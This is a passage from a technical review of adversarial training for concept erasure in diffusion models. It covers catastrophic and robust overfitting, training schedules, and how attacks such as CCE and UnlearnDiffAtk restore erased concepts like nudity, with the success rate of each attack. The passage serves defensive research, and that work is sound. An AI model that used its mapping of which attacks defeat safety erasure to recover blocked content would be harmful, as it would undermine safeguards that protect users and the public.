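By the same estimate, five steps would take about 5.9 hours in total and ten steps about 9.1 hours. Zhang and colleagues report neither, although five steps would still save almost three quarters of the time taken by the longer of their two settings. Removing the step from a single-step attack would save little, because about four fifths of the time for a single-step pass doesn't depend on the number of steps.

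The loss of robustness is less certain than the saving. The two rates correspond to 30 and 41 successful attacks on 142 prompts. If we treat the results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 5.1 points, so the gap of 7.7 points is about 1.5 standard errors. A prompt-by-prompt comparison would be more sensitive, since both models were tested with the same attack on the same prompts, but Zhang and colleagues give only the totals and report no repeated training runs. A 30-step attack probably does produce a more robust model, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

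It is also unclear how much the single step contributes. Zhang and colleagues give no separate step size for the fast version, only the 0.001 of the 30-step attack. Eval-Learn's reimplementation likewise has one step-size setting for both its PGD and "fast_at" options. If the fast version also used 0.001, its one step could move the prefix vector by at most $0.001\sqrt{768} \approx 0.028$, far less than the length of a real token embedding. The random start would then determine almost all of the perturbation, and the model would effectively have trained against random prefixes.

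With a step of 0.001, AdvUnlearn's search would cover only a thirtieth of its range. The result of 28.87% would then come mostly from other parts of the method, such as editing the text encoder and protecting it with a retain set. A run with a random prefix and no gradient step would settle this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

### How single-step training collapses

Image classifiers trained on single-step attacks can fail in a way that the 30-against-one comparison might not reveal. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and let attacks change each pixel value by at most 8/255. They tested each classifier with a strong PGD attack of 50 steps and ten random restarts.

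| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| The same, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.8 |
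| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Starting from a random perturbation made single-step training nearly as good as seven-step PGD in less than a fifth of the time. But starting from a zero perturbation, or doubling the step size, produced a classifier with no robustness. These two failed classifiers were as accurate on ordinary photographs as the successful ones, so clean accuracy did not reveal the failure.

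Catastrophic overfitting happens suddenly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a network during FGSM training at the same budget, and it collapsed around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so one step had solved the attacker's problem almost perfectly.

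After the collapse, the gradient at the starting point no longer leads to harmful perturbations, although many exist within the budget. Researchers call this gradient masking. The outer step trains only on inputs the attack finds, so it can lower its loss either by making the network robust or by making the attack fail. Once the attack fails, the network is in effect training on clean images.

### Why the collapse happens

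Wong and colleagues suspected that catastrophic overfitting came from a lack of variety in the training perturbations. FGSM from a zero start changes every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$ or by nothing, so training never includes perturbations in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD's perturbations to the corners of the allowed range too. The resulting network reached 50.64% accuracy under attack, against 50.48% with ordinary PGD and 0% with FGSM. Corners are therefore adequate training points, provided that an iterative search picks the right ones.

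They proposed that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. After the start and the step, some coordinates land inside the box instead of on its boundary, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Results for plain FGSM without a random start support this. With early stopping, reducing its step from 8/255 to 7/255 gave 45.35% accuracy under attack, compared with 45.60% with a random start and 36.35% with the full step.

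Perturbation length can't be the whole explanation. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) added noise of up to twice the budget to each image, took a full FGSM step from there, and did not clip the result back into the box. These perturbations are longer than those of FGSM with a random start, but training on them did not collapse. Training did collapse when they enlarged the step without adding noise. The noise-trained network's loss surface also stayed smooth around each image. Both groups agree that avoiding collapse requires the loss to stay nearly linear over the distance the step covers. Short steps stay within the region where this already holds, and noise during training seems to extend that region.

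A single component can destroy the linearity. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, and it collapsed in the same way as large networks. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. When they set it to zero, gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find comparable filters in deep networks.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines how the weights change during the collapse. Pan saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two saves, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Because the change barely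 affects the training loss, minimizing that loss does little to reverse it.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern that an attacker plants in training images so that a network reacts to the pattern instead of the picture. In this account, the network overfits to the single-step perturbation and treats it as a trigger. That would explain why accuracy under FGSM can jump to 86.7%, since the perturbation would indicate the correct answer.

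### Budget, step size and remedies

The risk of catastrophic overfitting rises with the perturbation budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that all the methods they compared performed about equally well up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10. Above that, plain FGSM failed. With a random start and the recommended step of $1.25\varepsilon$, FGSM worked up to 9/255, but accuracy under attack was 0% at 10/255.

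Step size and noise interact. With noise equal to the budget, de Jorge and colleagues obtained 49.68% robust accuracy at a step of $1.25\varepsilon$ and 0% at $1.5\varepsilon$. Both groups found that two-step PGD, with steps of half the budget, also collapses at large budgets.

Results on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, are inconsistent. At 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw training with a random start collapse after three epochs, while plain FGSM did not. De Jorge and colleagues saw the opposite, with plain FGSM at 0.08% robust accuracy and the random start at 16.49%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion say repeating ImageNet runs with different random seeds would take too much computation, so chance may explain the disagreement. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a single-step setting avoids collapse.

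*SORA* (2026) groups the remedies by whether they randomise the attack, add a penalty to the loss, adapt the step size or improve the starting point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment, which directly penalises curvature in the loss surface. It prevented collapse at budgets as high as 32/255, but it takes about three times as long as FGSM training because it has to differentiate through a gradient. De Jorge and colleagues' noise method, N-FGSM, matches or beats GradAlign without the extra training time.

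| Remedy | What it changes | Compute, relative to FGSM | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | Attack begins at a random point in the box | About 1 | Collapses at larger budgets |
| Smaller step | Attack stops short of the boundary | 1 | Trains only on smaller perturbations |
| N-FGSM | More noise, no clipping | About 1 | Needs retuning at the largest budgets |
| GradAlign | Penalty on changing gradients | About 3 | Differentiates through a gradient |
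| Early stopping | Ends training at the collapse | Below 1 | Loses clean accuracy |

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) attributes catastrophic overfitting to gradients concentrated in a few coordinates. The sign operation moves every coordinate by the same amount, even where the gradient is almost zero, so the step differs greatly from a concentrated gradient. The paper's method chooses the shape of the budget according to how concentrated the gradient is. It prevented collapse at 8/255 and took 1.02 times as long as FGSM training. Its best result, 49.62% on a standard set of strong attacks, also used a noisy start and an extra loss term, although the paper's title describes the solution as "noiseless".

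When robustness on held-out images drops, Pan's remedy replaces the current weights with their running average and leaves the attack unchanged. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs of Pan's base method collapsed without this reset, and none did with it. The reset fails for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. It works only with additional loss terms that keep the network's output on attacked images close to its output on clean ones.

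### What carries over to concept erasure

No study of concept erasure appears to report catastrophic overfitting. Zhang and colleagues do not mention it, and Kim and colleagues compare ten steps with twenty but do not test a single step. AEGIS also trains with single signed steps, and its low ASR for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk suggests that it didn't collapse completely. That result is only weak evidence against milder or more local failures, because UnlearnDiffAtk uses real tokens and the training attack uses free vectors. A model could mask its gradients around free vectors and still resist many typed prompts.

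The basic incentive is the same in erasure. The outer step can reduce its loss at the attacked input either by removing the concept from the neighbourhood or by changing the denoiser or text encoder so that the single-step attack no longer finds the concept. Both changes appear as a lower loss in the training log.

AdvUnlearn may also have its own version of the trigger. Its adversarial inputs always have an invented vector in front of the concept's name, and its retain prompts never do. The text encoder could learn to treat the invented vector as a signal to produce the erasure target without learning much about the concept. This is speculation, but varying the vector's position, or putting random vectors in front of some retain prompts, would make the shortcut less useful.

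The perturbation budgets used in concept erasure may be no safer from catastrophic overfitting than those used for images. RACE's bound of 0.1 is probably about 10% of a typical text embedding coordinate. On CIFAR-10, 8/255 is about 6% of a typical pixel value, and training with plain FGSM already leads to catastrophic overfitting at that budget. A one-step version of RACE with a step of 0.1 would resemble FGSM with a random start, which works only up to a certain budget. These ratios are only suggestive, because a denoiser may be more or less linear in its text embedding than a classifier is in its pixels.

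Other conditions make a collapse less likely. AdvUnlearn trains for 1,000 updates and RACE for 3,000. On CIFAR-10, a collapse around epoch 20 comes after roughly 8,000 updates, assuming batches of 128 images. AdvUnlearn also uses the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, so 1,000 updates can move each weight by only about 0.01. If Pan is right that the collapse is a slow drift of the weights, this limit makes it less likely. The noise and timestep also vary between attacks, which scatters the gradient and should make the perturbation harder to recognise.

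The fast version of AdvUnlearn also resembles N-FGSM, since it starts at a random vector, takes a signed step and never clips the result. If the random start is large compared with the step, the method should be well protected from catastrophic overfitting. However, de Jorge and colleagues found that training classifiers with noise alone gave no significant robustness against larger attacks. The setting that best avoids catastrophic overfitting may therefore also be the one where the attack adds the least robustness.

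Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that gradient alignment starts at 0.5 or higher in a wide single-layer network with random initial weights, which helps to explain why FGSM training works at first. Erasure starts from a trained model, so this result doesn't apply. The developer can measure alignment before training, and if it is already low at the planned budget, a single-step attack is a poor choice.

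### Checking for collapse during training

The standard check compares a single-step attack with a many-step attack while training is still running. For erasure, it could work as follows:

1. Pause every 50 passes and freeze the weights.
2. Run the single-step attack with its training settings, and record the starting point.
3. Run a 50-step attack from the same starting point, restricted to the same budget, and repeat it from a few other random points.
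4. Compute the attack loss of each result on new noise and timesteps, and generate an image from each.

A small, stable gap between the single-step and 50-step attack losses means that one step is still adequate. The warning sign is that the single-step loss rises, as it would if the model were becoming more robust, while the 50-step attack still reaches a low loss and produces images that show the concept.

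Both attacks must have the same budget, or the longer one may be stronger only because it can move further. AdvUnlearn has no explicit budget, so the developer has to set one for the check, such as a box around the random start with a half-width equal to the size of the single step. If that step is only 0.001, both attacks will hardly move and the check will pass almost automatically. A second comparison with a half-width of 0.03, the range of the 30-step attack, would then be more informative.

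Pan's experiments show why the second attack needs many steps. During the collapse, robust accuracy measured with a three-step attack rose to 86%, while a ten-step attack showed the network failing. The angle between the single-step and multi-step directions began to widen 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped, and the drop took only 75 batches. Measuring that angle requires no extra attack runs and gives an earlier warning than the loss.

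At AdvUnlearn's rate of 2.3 seconds per step, a 50-step attack takes just under two minutes. Twenty checks would add about 38 minutes to the 3.4 hours of single-step training. With five starting points per check, they would add over three hours and nearly double the training time, but the total would still be less than a third of the 30-step version's. Reusing a small set of noisy latents within each check should reduce the added time considerably.

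If the check fails, the developer can return to weights saved before the collapse. Wong and colleagues recovered robustness this way by monitoring PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images, but their early-stopped networks had much lower clean accuracy. In erasure, stopping early would more likely leave the concept incompletely erased. Resuming from the last good weights with a multi-step attack is probably better, since it keeps the time already saved by single-step training.

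### A search without gradient steps

RECE, which Gong and colleagues presented in 2024, avoids gradient steps altogether. It builds on UCE's direct edit of the cross-attention weights. Let $W_i$ be the matrices that carry the text embedding into the cross-attention layers of the original model, and $W'_i$ the edited ones. RECE looks for an embedding $c'$ that the edited matrices treat as the original matrices treated the concept $c$:

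$$\min_{c'} \sum_i \| W'_i c' - W_i c \|_2^2 + \lambda \|c'\|_2^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c' = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_i W_i'^{\top} W'_i\Big)^{-1} \sum_i W_i'^{\top} W_i\, c$$

The loss is exactly quadratic in $c'$, so the formula gives the true minimum without a step size or random start, and gradient masking cannot affect the result. RECE then erases $c'$ with another UCE edit and repeats the search. Instead of a budget, it uses the penalty $\lambda$ to keep $c'$ short, which limits how much each further edit disturbs other concepts.

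The search suits UCE because both are linear. UCE redirects a concept by giving it the original output of a harmless phrase, which amounts to multiplying every $W_i$ on the right by the same matrix $M$. If $M$ is invertible, the embedding $M^{-1}c$ undoes the edit exactly in every layer, and RECE with a small $\lambda$ comes close to finding it. An erasure that changes the denoiser's other weights, as ESD does for nudity, has no such simple inverse.

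The closed form also narrows the threat model. RECE searches for inputs that reproduce the concept's signals in the cross-attention layers, without considering the picture, so it can miss inputs that produce a similar picture through different signals. It also ignores the text encoder, so $c'$ need not correspond to any prompt. According to *TEA*, methods that edit cross-attention weights in closed form remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

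## How long training runs: repeated attacks and robust overfitting

Every outer step changes the weights, so an adversarial embedding that restored the concept before the step may fail after it, and a different one may start to work. The inner attack therefore has to run more than once. Methods differ in how often they repeat it, how many weight updates they make with each embedding, and whether they keep earlier embeddings.

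AdvUnlearn and RACE run a new attack before every update. S-GRACE works in a few rounds, each of which produces a small pool of embeddings. Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, complete the whole search first and then erase the concept once, starting again from the original model. Yin and colleagues timed all of these methods on a single concept, along with plain ESD:

| Method | Adversarial embeddings | Attack (minutes) | Erasure (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
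|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | None | – | 40 | 40 |
| AdvUnlearn | 800 | 950 | 220 | 1,170 |
| RACE | 1,000 | 30 | 42 | 72 |
| S-GRACE | 32 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| STEREO | Not counted | 33 | 7 | 40 |

AdvUnlearn and RACE ran for fewer updates here than in their original papers. If training time grows in proportion to the number of updates, AdvUnlearn's usual 1,000 passes would take about 24 hours, close to the 22 hours that Zhang and colleagues' timings imply. RACE's usual 3,000 updates would take about 3.6 hours, plus 40 minutes for the ESD model it starts from.

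A single attack takes about as long in S-GRACE (2.3 seconds) as in RACE (1.8 seconds). S-GRACE finishes sooner because it runs 32 attacks instead of 1,000 and because its outer step doesn't involve the denoiser.

### A new attack before every update

RACE makes 2,000 updates when it erases an object, instead of its usual 3,000. Both methods use each embedding for one update and then discard it.

The advantage is that the attack always targets the current weights. But neither method rechecks old embeddings, so a later update could undo the protection from an earlier one. Since every attack starts from the same word, similar embeddings probably recur, but neither Kim and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues test this.

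Srivatsan and colleagues see a deeper problem. Under this schedule, the model has to defend against a growing set of adversarial prompts while still drawing everything else well. They argue that these demands conflict, so either the robustness or the ordinary images suffer. (They also describe RACE as single-step adversarial training, although only its timestep is single.)

The damage that RACE does to ordinary images fits this argument, but some of it may come from longer training. RACE models receive 2,000 to 3,000 more updates than the ESD models they start from, and Kim and colleagues did not train an ESD model for the same extra time without an attack. The extra updates can't explain all of the damage, because the Van Gogh model received more of them than the object models and lost much less image quality.

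### Rounds and pools

In each round, S-GRACE freezes the weights and searches for eight embeddings, taking ten gradient steps for each. It then updates the text encoder 50 times, using a loss averaged over all eight. The next round attacks the updated weights. Four rounds produce 32 embeddings and 200 updates. The loss includes only the current round's embeddings, so the method presumably discards earlier ones.

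Each embedding therefore serves for 50 updates instead of one. This saves a lot of time, but the encoder can adapt to those eight points while the attack stands still. A larger pool should make this harder, and Yin and colleagues tested one when erasing nudity:

| Embeddings per round | ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.68% | 15.01 | 29.44 |
| 16 | 11.97% | 15.96 | 29.21 |

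They conclude that the larger pool improves robustness, but on their 142 test prompts the two rates correspond to 18 and 17 successful attacks. FID got worse by almost one point. With one training run for each setting, the experiment gives no good reason to prefer 16.

Yin and colleagues did not vary the number of rounds. Varying it might have been more informative, because an extra round attacks whatever the previous erasure left behind, while a bigger pool adds more attacks on the same weights and may find much the same embeddings.

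The schedule also needs a rule for when to stop, and S-GRACE stops after the fourth round. Stopping when the attack no longer finds the concept would be unreliable, because the attack may never have found it. The CLIP scores of S-GRACE's embeddings don't distinguish an erased concept from one the attack missed. They averaged 21.07 for Van Gogh, which the method erased completely, and 20.83 for illegal activity, which it largely failed to erase.

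### One long search, then one erasure

STEREO searches for adversarial prompts before making its final edit. Its first stage, "Search Thoroughly Enough", alternates between erasing the concept and attacking the resulting model with a concept inversion attack like CCE. Each round adds to a collection of strong adversarial prompts.

The second stage, "Robustly Erase Once", discards the weights from the first stage and keeps only the prompts. It then fine-tunes the original model once against all the prompts. The finished model therefore avoids the damage that repeated erasure leaves in the other two schedules.

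The target for this final edit comes from compositional guidance, a way of combining several concepts in one noise prediction:

$$\tilde\Phi = \Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, \varnothing) + \sum_{j} \eta_j \left[\, \Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c_j) - \Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, \varnothing) \,\right]$$

A positive weight $\eta_j$ pulls the image towards concept $c_j$, and a negative weight pushes it away. ESD's target is the special case with one concept and a negative weight. STEREO steers away from the prompts that its first stage found, and also includes an anchor concept, which represents content the model should keep. Srivatsan and colleagues say that this protects ordinary images without the external prompts that AdvUnlearn needs.

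The weak point is that the training never attacks the final model. The first stage found its prompts by attacking other weights, so it can't find new gaps that the second stage opens. In image classification, a network trained on a fixed set of perturbations made for another network usually remains vulnerable to new attacks. An embedding learned on an edited model also may not represent the same thing in the original, since *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models* found that learned embeddings are specific to the model.

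STEREO nevertheless does well against attacks like the one it uses in training. In tests by Yin and colleagues, CCE brought nudity back in 5.63% of cases for STEREO and 57.75% for AdvUnlearn. The results for UnlearnDiffAtk are less clear. Yin and colleagues measured an ASR of 30.99% for STEREO, worse than AdvUnlearn's 21.13%, but *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports only 8% for STEREO with the same attack and concept. Differences in the prompts or the classifier may explain the gap, but it is too large to treat the two figures as interchangeable.

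Sources also disagree about how much STEREO damages other images. Yin and colleagues list an FID of 15.70 for STEREO after nudity erasure, only slightly worse than AdvUnlearn's 15.04, and a better CLIP score (30.23 against 29.30). But *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring* finds that STEREO significantly degrades the concepts it should preserve, and *SuMa* (2025) reports that STEREO withstands CCE but reduces image quality. Both papers propose competing methods, so their comparisons may not be impartial.

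The measurements may still be compatible. FID here is computed with captions of everyday scenes, most of which have little to do with the erased concept, so a model can score well and still have lost a closely related concept. *SuMa* deals with narrow concepts, such as a garbage truck among other trucks, where that kind of loss matters most.

Yin and colleagues say that STEREO requires significant computation, but they timed it at 40 minutes, the same as plain ESD and a little over half of RACE's time. Other methods can also use STEREO's first stage on its own, as *SuMa* does. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring* suggests combining that stage with its own method.

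### Robust overfitting in image classifiers

All of these schedules could run longer, though it isn't obvious that they should. Training an ordinary image classifier past convergence seldom does much harm, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that adversarial training behaves differently.

In one experiment, a network trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, with tenfold cuts to the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust error, the share of attacked images that the network classifies wrongly, fell to about 47% on the test images just after the first cut. It then rose for the rest of training and ended above 50%, while robust error on the training images kept falling, a pattern called robust overfitting.

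Catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, is sudden and comes from single-step attacks that stop working. In robust overfitting, the attack still works and the network becomes more robust, but only on its training images.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. With early stopping, ordinary PGD training reached a robust error of about 43% on a larger network, matching the published result of TRADES, which researchers had regarded as a clear advance. Rice and colleagues also tried weight penalties and several kinds of image augmentation. None of these beat early stopping on its own, though extra unlabelled images did help.

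Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, later tried to explain robust overfitting by linking it to sharp minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot. They trained the network to keep its loss low under perturbations of both the images and the weights. Without the weight perturbation, accuracy under attack fell from 52.79% at the best epoch to 44.44% at the last. With it, accuracy fell only from 55.39% to 54.73%.

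Averaging the weights over many training steps also tends to lead to flatter minima. *Robust Overfitting May Be Mitigated by Properly Learned Smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combined weight averaging with softer training labels, which considerably reduced the drop in robustness.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, traced robust overfitting to training examples whose loss stays small even under a strong attack. Weak attacks did not cause robust overfitting in their experiments. This may be relevant to erasure, where inner attacks are often weak. An embedding that no longer brings the concept back resembles those low-loss examples, and S-GRACE's last two rounds on Van Gogh consisted mostly of such embeddings.

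### Training and test data for a single concept

Rice and colleagues could compare 50,000 training images with 10,000 test images. When a developer erases one concept, it is less clear what the two sets would be, because several parts of the input vary:

| Part of the input | During training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and timestep | New random samples | New random samples |
| Prompt | The concept's name | 142 sentences for nudity, 50 for a style |
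| Perturbation | A free vector or a shift in the text embedding | Usually real tokens |

The model can't memorise the noise, because training rarely or never repeats a sample. But RACE and AdvUnlearn train on a single prompt thousands of times, so the model could become very robust around the word "nudity" and less robust around sentences that lead to nude images without using the word.

If robust overfitting occurred in erasure, the training attack on the concept's name would therefore succeed less and less often, while UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on other prompts would fall at first and then rise.

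The length of training gives some reason to think that robust overfitting is uncommon in concept erasure. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 images takes about 39,000 updates in its first 100 epochs, whereas erasure methods make between 200 and 3,000, with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. However, erasure methods start from a trained model, which may need fewer updates to overfit to one prompt. S-GRACE's training is most like a classifier's, because it reuses a fixed set of examples 50 times, but its short rounds limit how far it can overfit to each set.

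No published study of concept erasure seems to plot robustness against the number of updates. Kim et al., Zhang et al. and Yin et al. report ASR only for the finished model. It is therefore unknown whether AdvUnlearn's 1,000 passes are too few, too many or about right, and whether RACE's 3,000 updates work better than 1,000 would. Zhang et al. cite papers on extra data and on fast adversarial training, but not the one on robust overfitting.

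The computing time probably explains some of this. UnlearnDiffAtk needs up to 2,000 gradient computations per prompt. If each took 0.18 seconds, as a step of RACE's attack does, testing one set of weights on 142 prompts would take about 14 hours. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring* gives an average attack time of 14.74 minutes against STEREO. If that figure is per prompt, the same test would take 35 hours. A curve with ten points would take between six days and two weeks.

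A developer who only wants to know when to stop training could test on twenty held-out prompts, which would take about two hours per test at the faster rate. The ASR would be imprecise, but a large rise would still be visible. These prompts should not appear in the final evaluation, because choosing the best weights on the test set makes the result look better than it is.

The nearest thing to such a validation set appears in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024). The method fine-tunes a model to draw the concept more strongly, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction, scaled by a factor $\alpha$. The developer raises $\alpha$ until a score for the remaining concept drops below 0.24. A score based only on the concept's name was misleadingly low, because concept inversion could still recover the concept. Adding learned adversarial embeddings to the check led to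 a better choice of $\alpha$. The same check would work for choosing the number of updates, provided its embeddings differ from those used in training.

Zhang and colleagues chose the weight of the retain loss by a greedy search between 0 and 1, settling on 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for styles and objects. They don't mention separate validation prompts, so their reported ASR may be slightly optimistic.

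Weight averaging would be the easiest remedy to try, since it adds almost no computing time. The published algorithms for RACE and AdvUnlearn return the last weights without averaging. Averaging might also reduce the noise from training on one random timestep at a time, even if robust overfitting does not occur.

### Extra data and the retain set

Zhang and colleagues did carry over the lesson that extra data helps. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 unlabelled images to the image classification dataset CIFAR-10, labelled them with a standard classifier, and trained on them adversarially. Accuracy under attack rose by more than five percentage points over the best earlier results.

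AdvUnlearn's extra data is its retain set, whose prompts have the form "a photo of [object]". Each update draws five of the 243 prompts, so training goes through the set about 20 times. The inner attack never perturbs these prompts, whereas in classification the extra images are also adversarial training examples. The retain set protects ordinary images but does not make the attacks more varied.

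On the denoiser, the retain set undid about 80% of the inner attack's damage to FID but also about 70% of its gain in robustness, and the ASR for nudity went back up from 43.48% to 64.79%. In classification, by contrast, extra data improved robustness.

The ASR of 43.48% isn't possible on 142 prompts, since 61 successes give 42.96% and 62 give 43.66%. It may come from a different number of prompts or contain a copying error. Either would change the percentages above a little but not the overall pattern.

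AdvUnlearn combines robustness and image quality much better when it edits the text encoder. But Zhang and colleagues did not report results for a text encoder trained with the attack but without the retain set, so the retain set's separate contribution is unclear in this case.

Its contents matter as well. Zhang and colleagues compared object names from two image collections, ImageNet and COCO, with the same number of prompts from each. They also tested each source with and without the language-model filter:

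| Source of retain prompts | Filtered | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No | 51.41% | 19.09 | 0.301 |
| ImageNet | Yes | 45.07% | 19.10 | 0.299 |
| COCO | No | 38.03% | 18.85 | 0.293 |
| COCO | Yes | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |

The filter lowers the ASR for both sources. It makes sense to leave out prompts that often yield bare skin, because they train the model to keep what the ESD term trains it to remove. Such prompts may also explain part of the difference between the sources, since ImageNet's classes include swimwear and underwear. But the filter should have caught most of those, and ImageNet still does much worse than COCO after filtering.

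Some of that remaining difference is a trade-off with image quality, since the ImageNet models have higher CLIP scores. A stronger retain loss also shifts the balance toward image quality. With a retain loss weight of 0.7, the filtered COCO model matches the CLIP score of the filtered ImageNet model, but its ASR is still about 8 points lower. COCO therefore seems to be the better source, although Zhang and colleagues don't explain why.

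FID ranges only from 18.85 to 19.34 across the four retain sets, while ASR varies by 30 points. A developer who chose a retain set by image quality alone could easily pick one that leaves the model more than twice as vulnerable.

A closer equivalent of Carmon's extra images would be more prompts that show the erased concept, each with its own inner attack. Pham and colleagues came close to this when they trained AdvUnlearn on varied scenes. Repeating that experiment with UnlearnDiffAtk, ideally at several points during training, would show whether the varied scenes also make the model more robust to attack.

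## Which test-time attacks the training attack covers

Training on varied prompts exposes a model to a wider range of inputs, but an attacker also chooses the kind of attack. If erasure works like adversarial training in image classification, an erased model should withstand test attacks that resemble its training attack and may fail against others.

### AdvUnlearn under four attacks

Zhang and colleagues attacked AdvUnlearn models for six concepts. Three of their four attacks produce prompts of real tokens, and the fourth, CCE, produces a learned token embedding. PH2P resembles PEZ but has a different objective. The table lists the access each attack assumes and its success rate.

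| Attack | Access assumed | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute | Tench | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Erased model's weights | 21.13% | 2% | 6% | 14% | 4% | 8% |
| PEZ | A picture of the concept | 3.52% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PH2P | A picture of the concept | 5.63% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| CCE | Weights, pictures, and a way to load an embedding | 39.44% | 28% | 36% | 48% | 24% | 44% |

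AdvUnlearn trains against a vector that can't be typed as a prompt, but it holds up fairly well against attacks that use only typed prompts. The CCE attack succeeds more often than any of them on every concept. On nudity, it succeeds with 56 of the 142 prompts, compared with 30 for UnlearnDiffAtk, and on the parachute it leads by 34 points.

PEZ's low scores are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. PEZ doesn't use the erased model, and in tests by Xiang and colleagues it recovered Van Gogh's style from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 in only 40% of cases. It succeeded in 2% of cases against plain ESD, so it can't be used to measure what the inner attack added. UnlearnDiffAtk is more informative because in the same tests it succeeded in 96% of cases on the unedited model, 32% on ESD and 2% on AdvUnlearn.

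### Why CCE gets through

Real tokens are a special case of free vectors, so it makes sense that training on free vectors helps against typed prompts. The same reasoning doesn't extend to every other attack that uses free vectors. CCE differs from AdvUnlearn's inner attack in at least four ways:

- **Budget:** AdvUnlearn's vector can travel only as far as 30 small steps take it from a random start, while textual inversion has no stated limit.
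- **Loss:** AdvUnlearn matches the original model's predictions, while CCE learns to denoise pictures.
- **Data:** AdvUnlearn generates its noisy latents from the concept's name, while CCE learns from images of the concept.
- **Role in the prompt:** AdvUnlearn always places its vector in front of the concept's name, while CCE's vector stands for the concept itself.

Because of the last difference, the outer step never trains the model on an input that lacks the concept's name. AdvUnlearn's "replace" variant, which puts the vector in place of the name, comes closer to CCE. Zhang and colleagues tested that variant only against UnlearnDiffAtk, so we don't know whether it would resist CCE better.

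Zhang and colleagues attribute CCE's success to its larger search space. They also point out that textual inversion was designed to teach a model things it has never seen. Some of CCE's success may therefore come from the model's general ability to draw whatever the example pictures show.

Yin and colleagues offer another explanation. CCE succeeded against their method, S-GRACE, in 59.86% of nudity tests, which they list as a limitation. They argue that CCE captures the concept better because it uses many samples, while their training attack uses one. This is plausible, but AdvUnlearn draws a new sample at each of its 30 attack steps, and CCE still succeeded against it in 57.75% of the same tests, only three prompts fewer. S-GRACE also uses the same kind of loss as CCE, so sharing a loss isn't enough to stop the attack either.

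In that test, CCE reached 71.13% against RACE and 5.63% against STEREO, which trains on an attack similar to CCE. The STEREO result is the best evidence in this comparison that the training attack determines which test attacks a model withstands.

### How the CCE figures vary

Reported success rates for CCE differ a lot between papers. The table below lists its rates against four models, including results from *To Erase, or Not to Erase*.

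| Concept | Source | Unedited | ESD | AdvUnlearn | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Zhang and colleagues | – | – | 39.44% | – |
| Nudity | Yin and colleagues | – | – | 57.75% | 5.63% |
| Nudity | *To Erase, or Not to Erase* | 84.85% | 86.14% | 67.68% | 5.43% |
| Van Gogh | Zhang and colleagues | – | – | 28% | – |
| Van Gogh | Xiang and colleagues | 60% | 8% | 44% | 4% |
| Van Gogh | *To Erase, or Not to Erase* | 65.50% | 27.20% | 54.88% | 16.89% |
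| Garbage truck | Zhang and colleagues | – | – | 44% | – |
| Garbage truck | *To Erase, or Not to Erase* | 97.14% | 93.81% | 91.32% | 9.76% |

AdvUnlearn's own paper reports the lowest attack success rate against it for all three concepts. For the garbage truck, the two figures are 47 points apart. Differences in the images, prompts or search length could all contribute.

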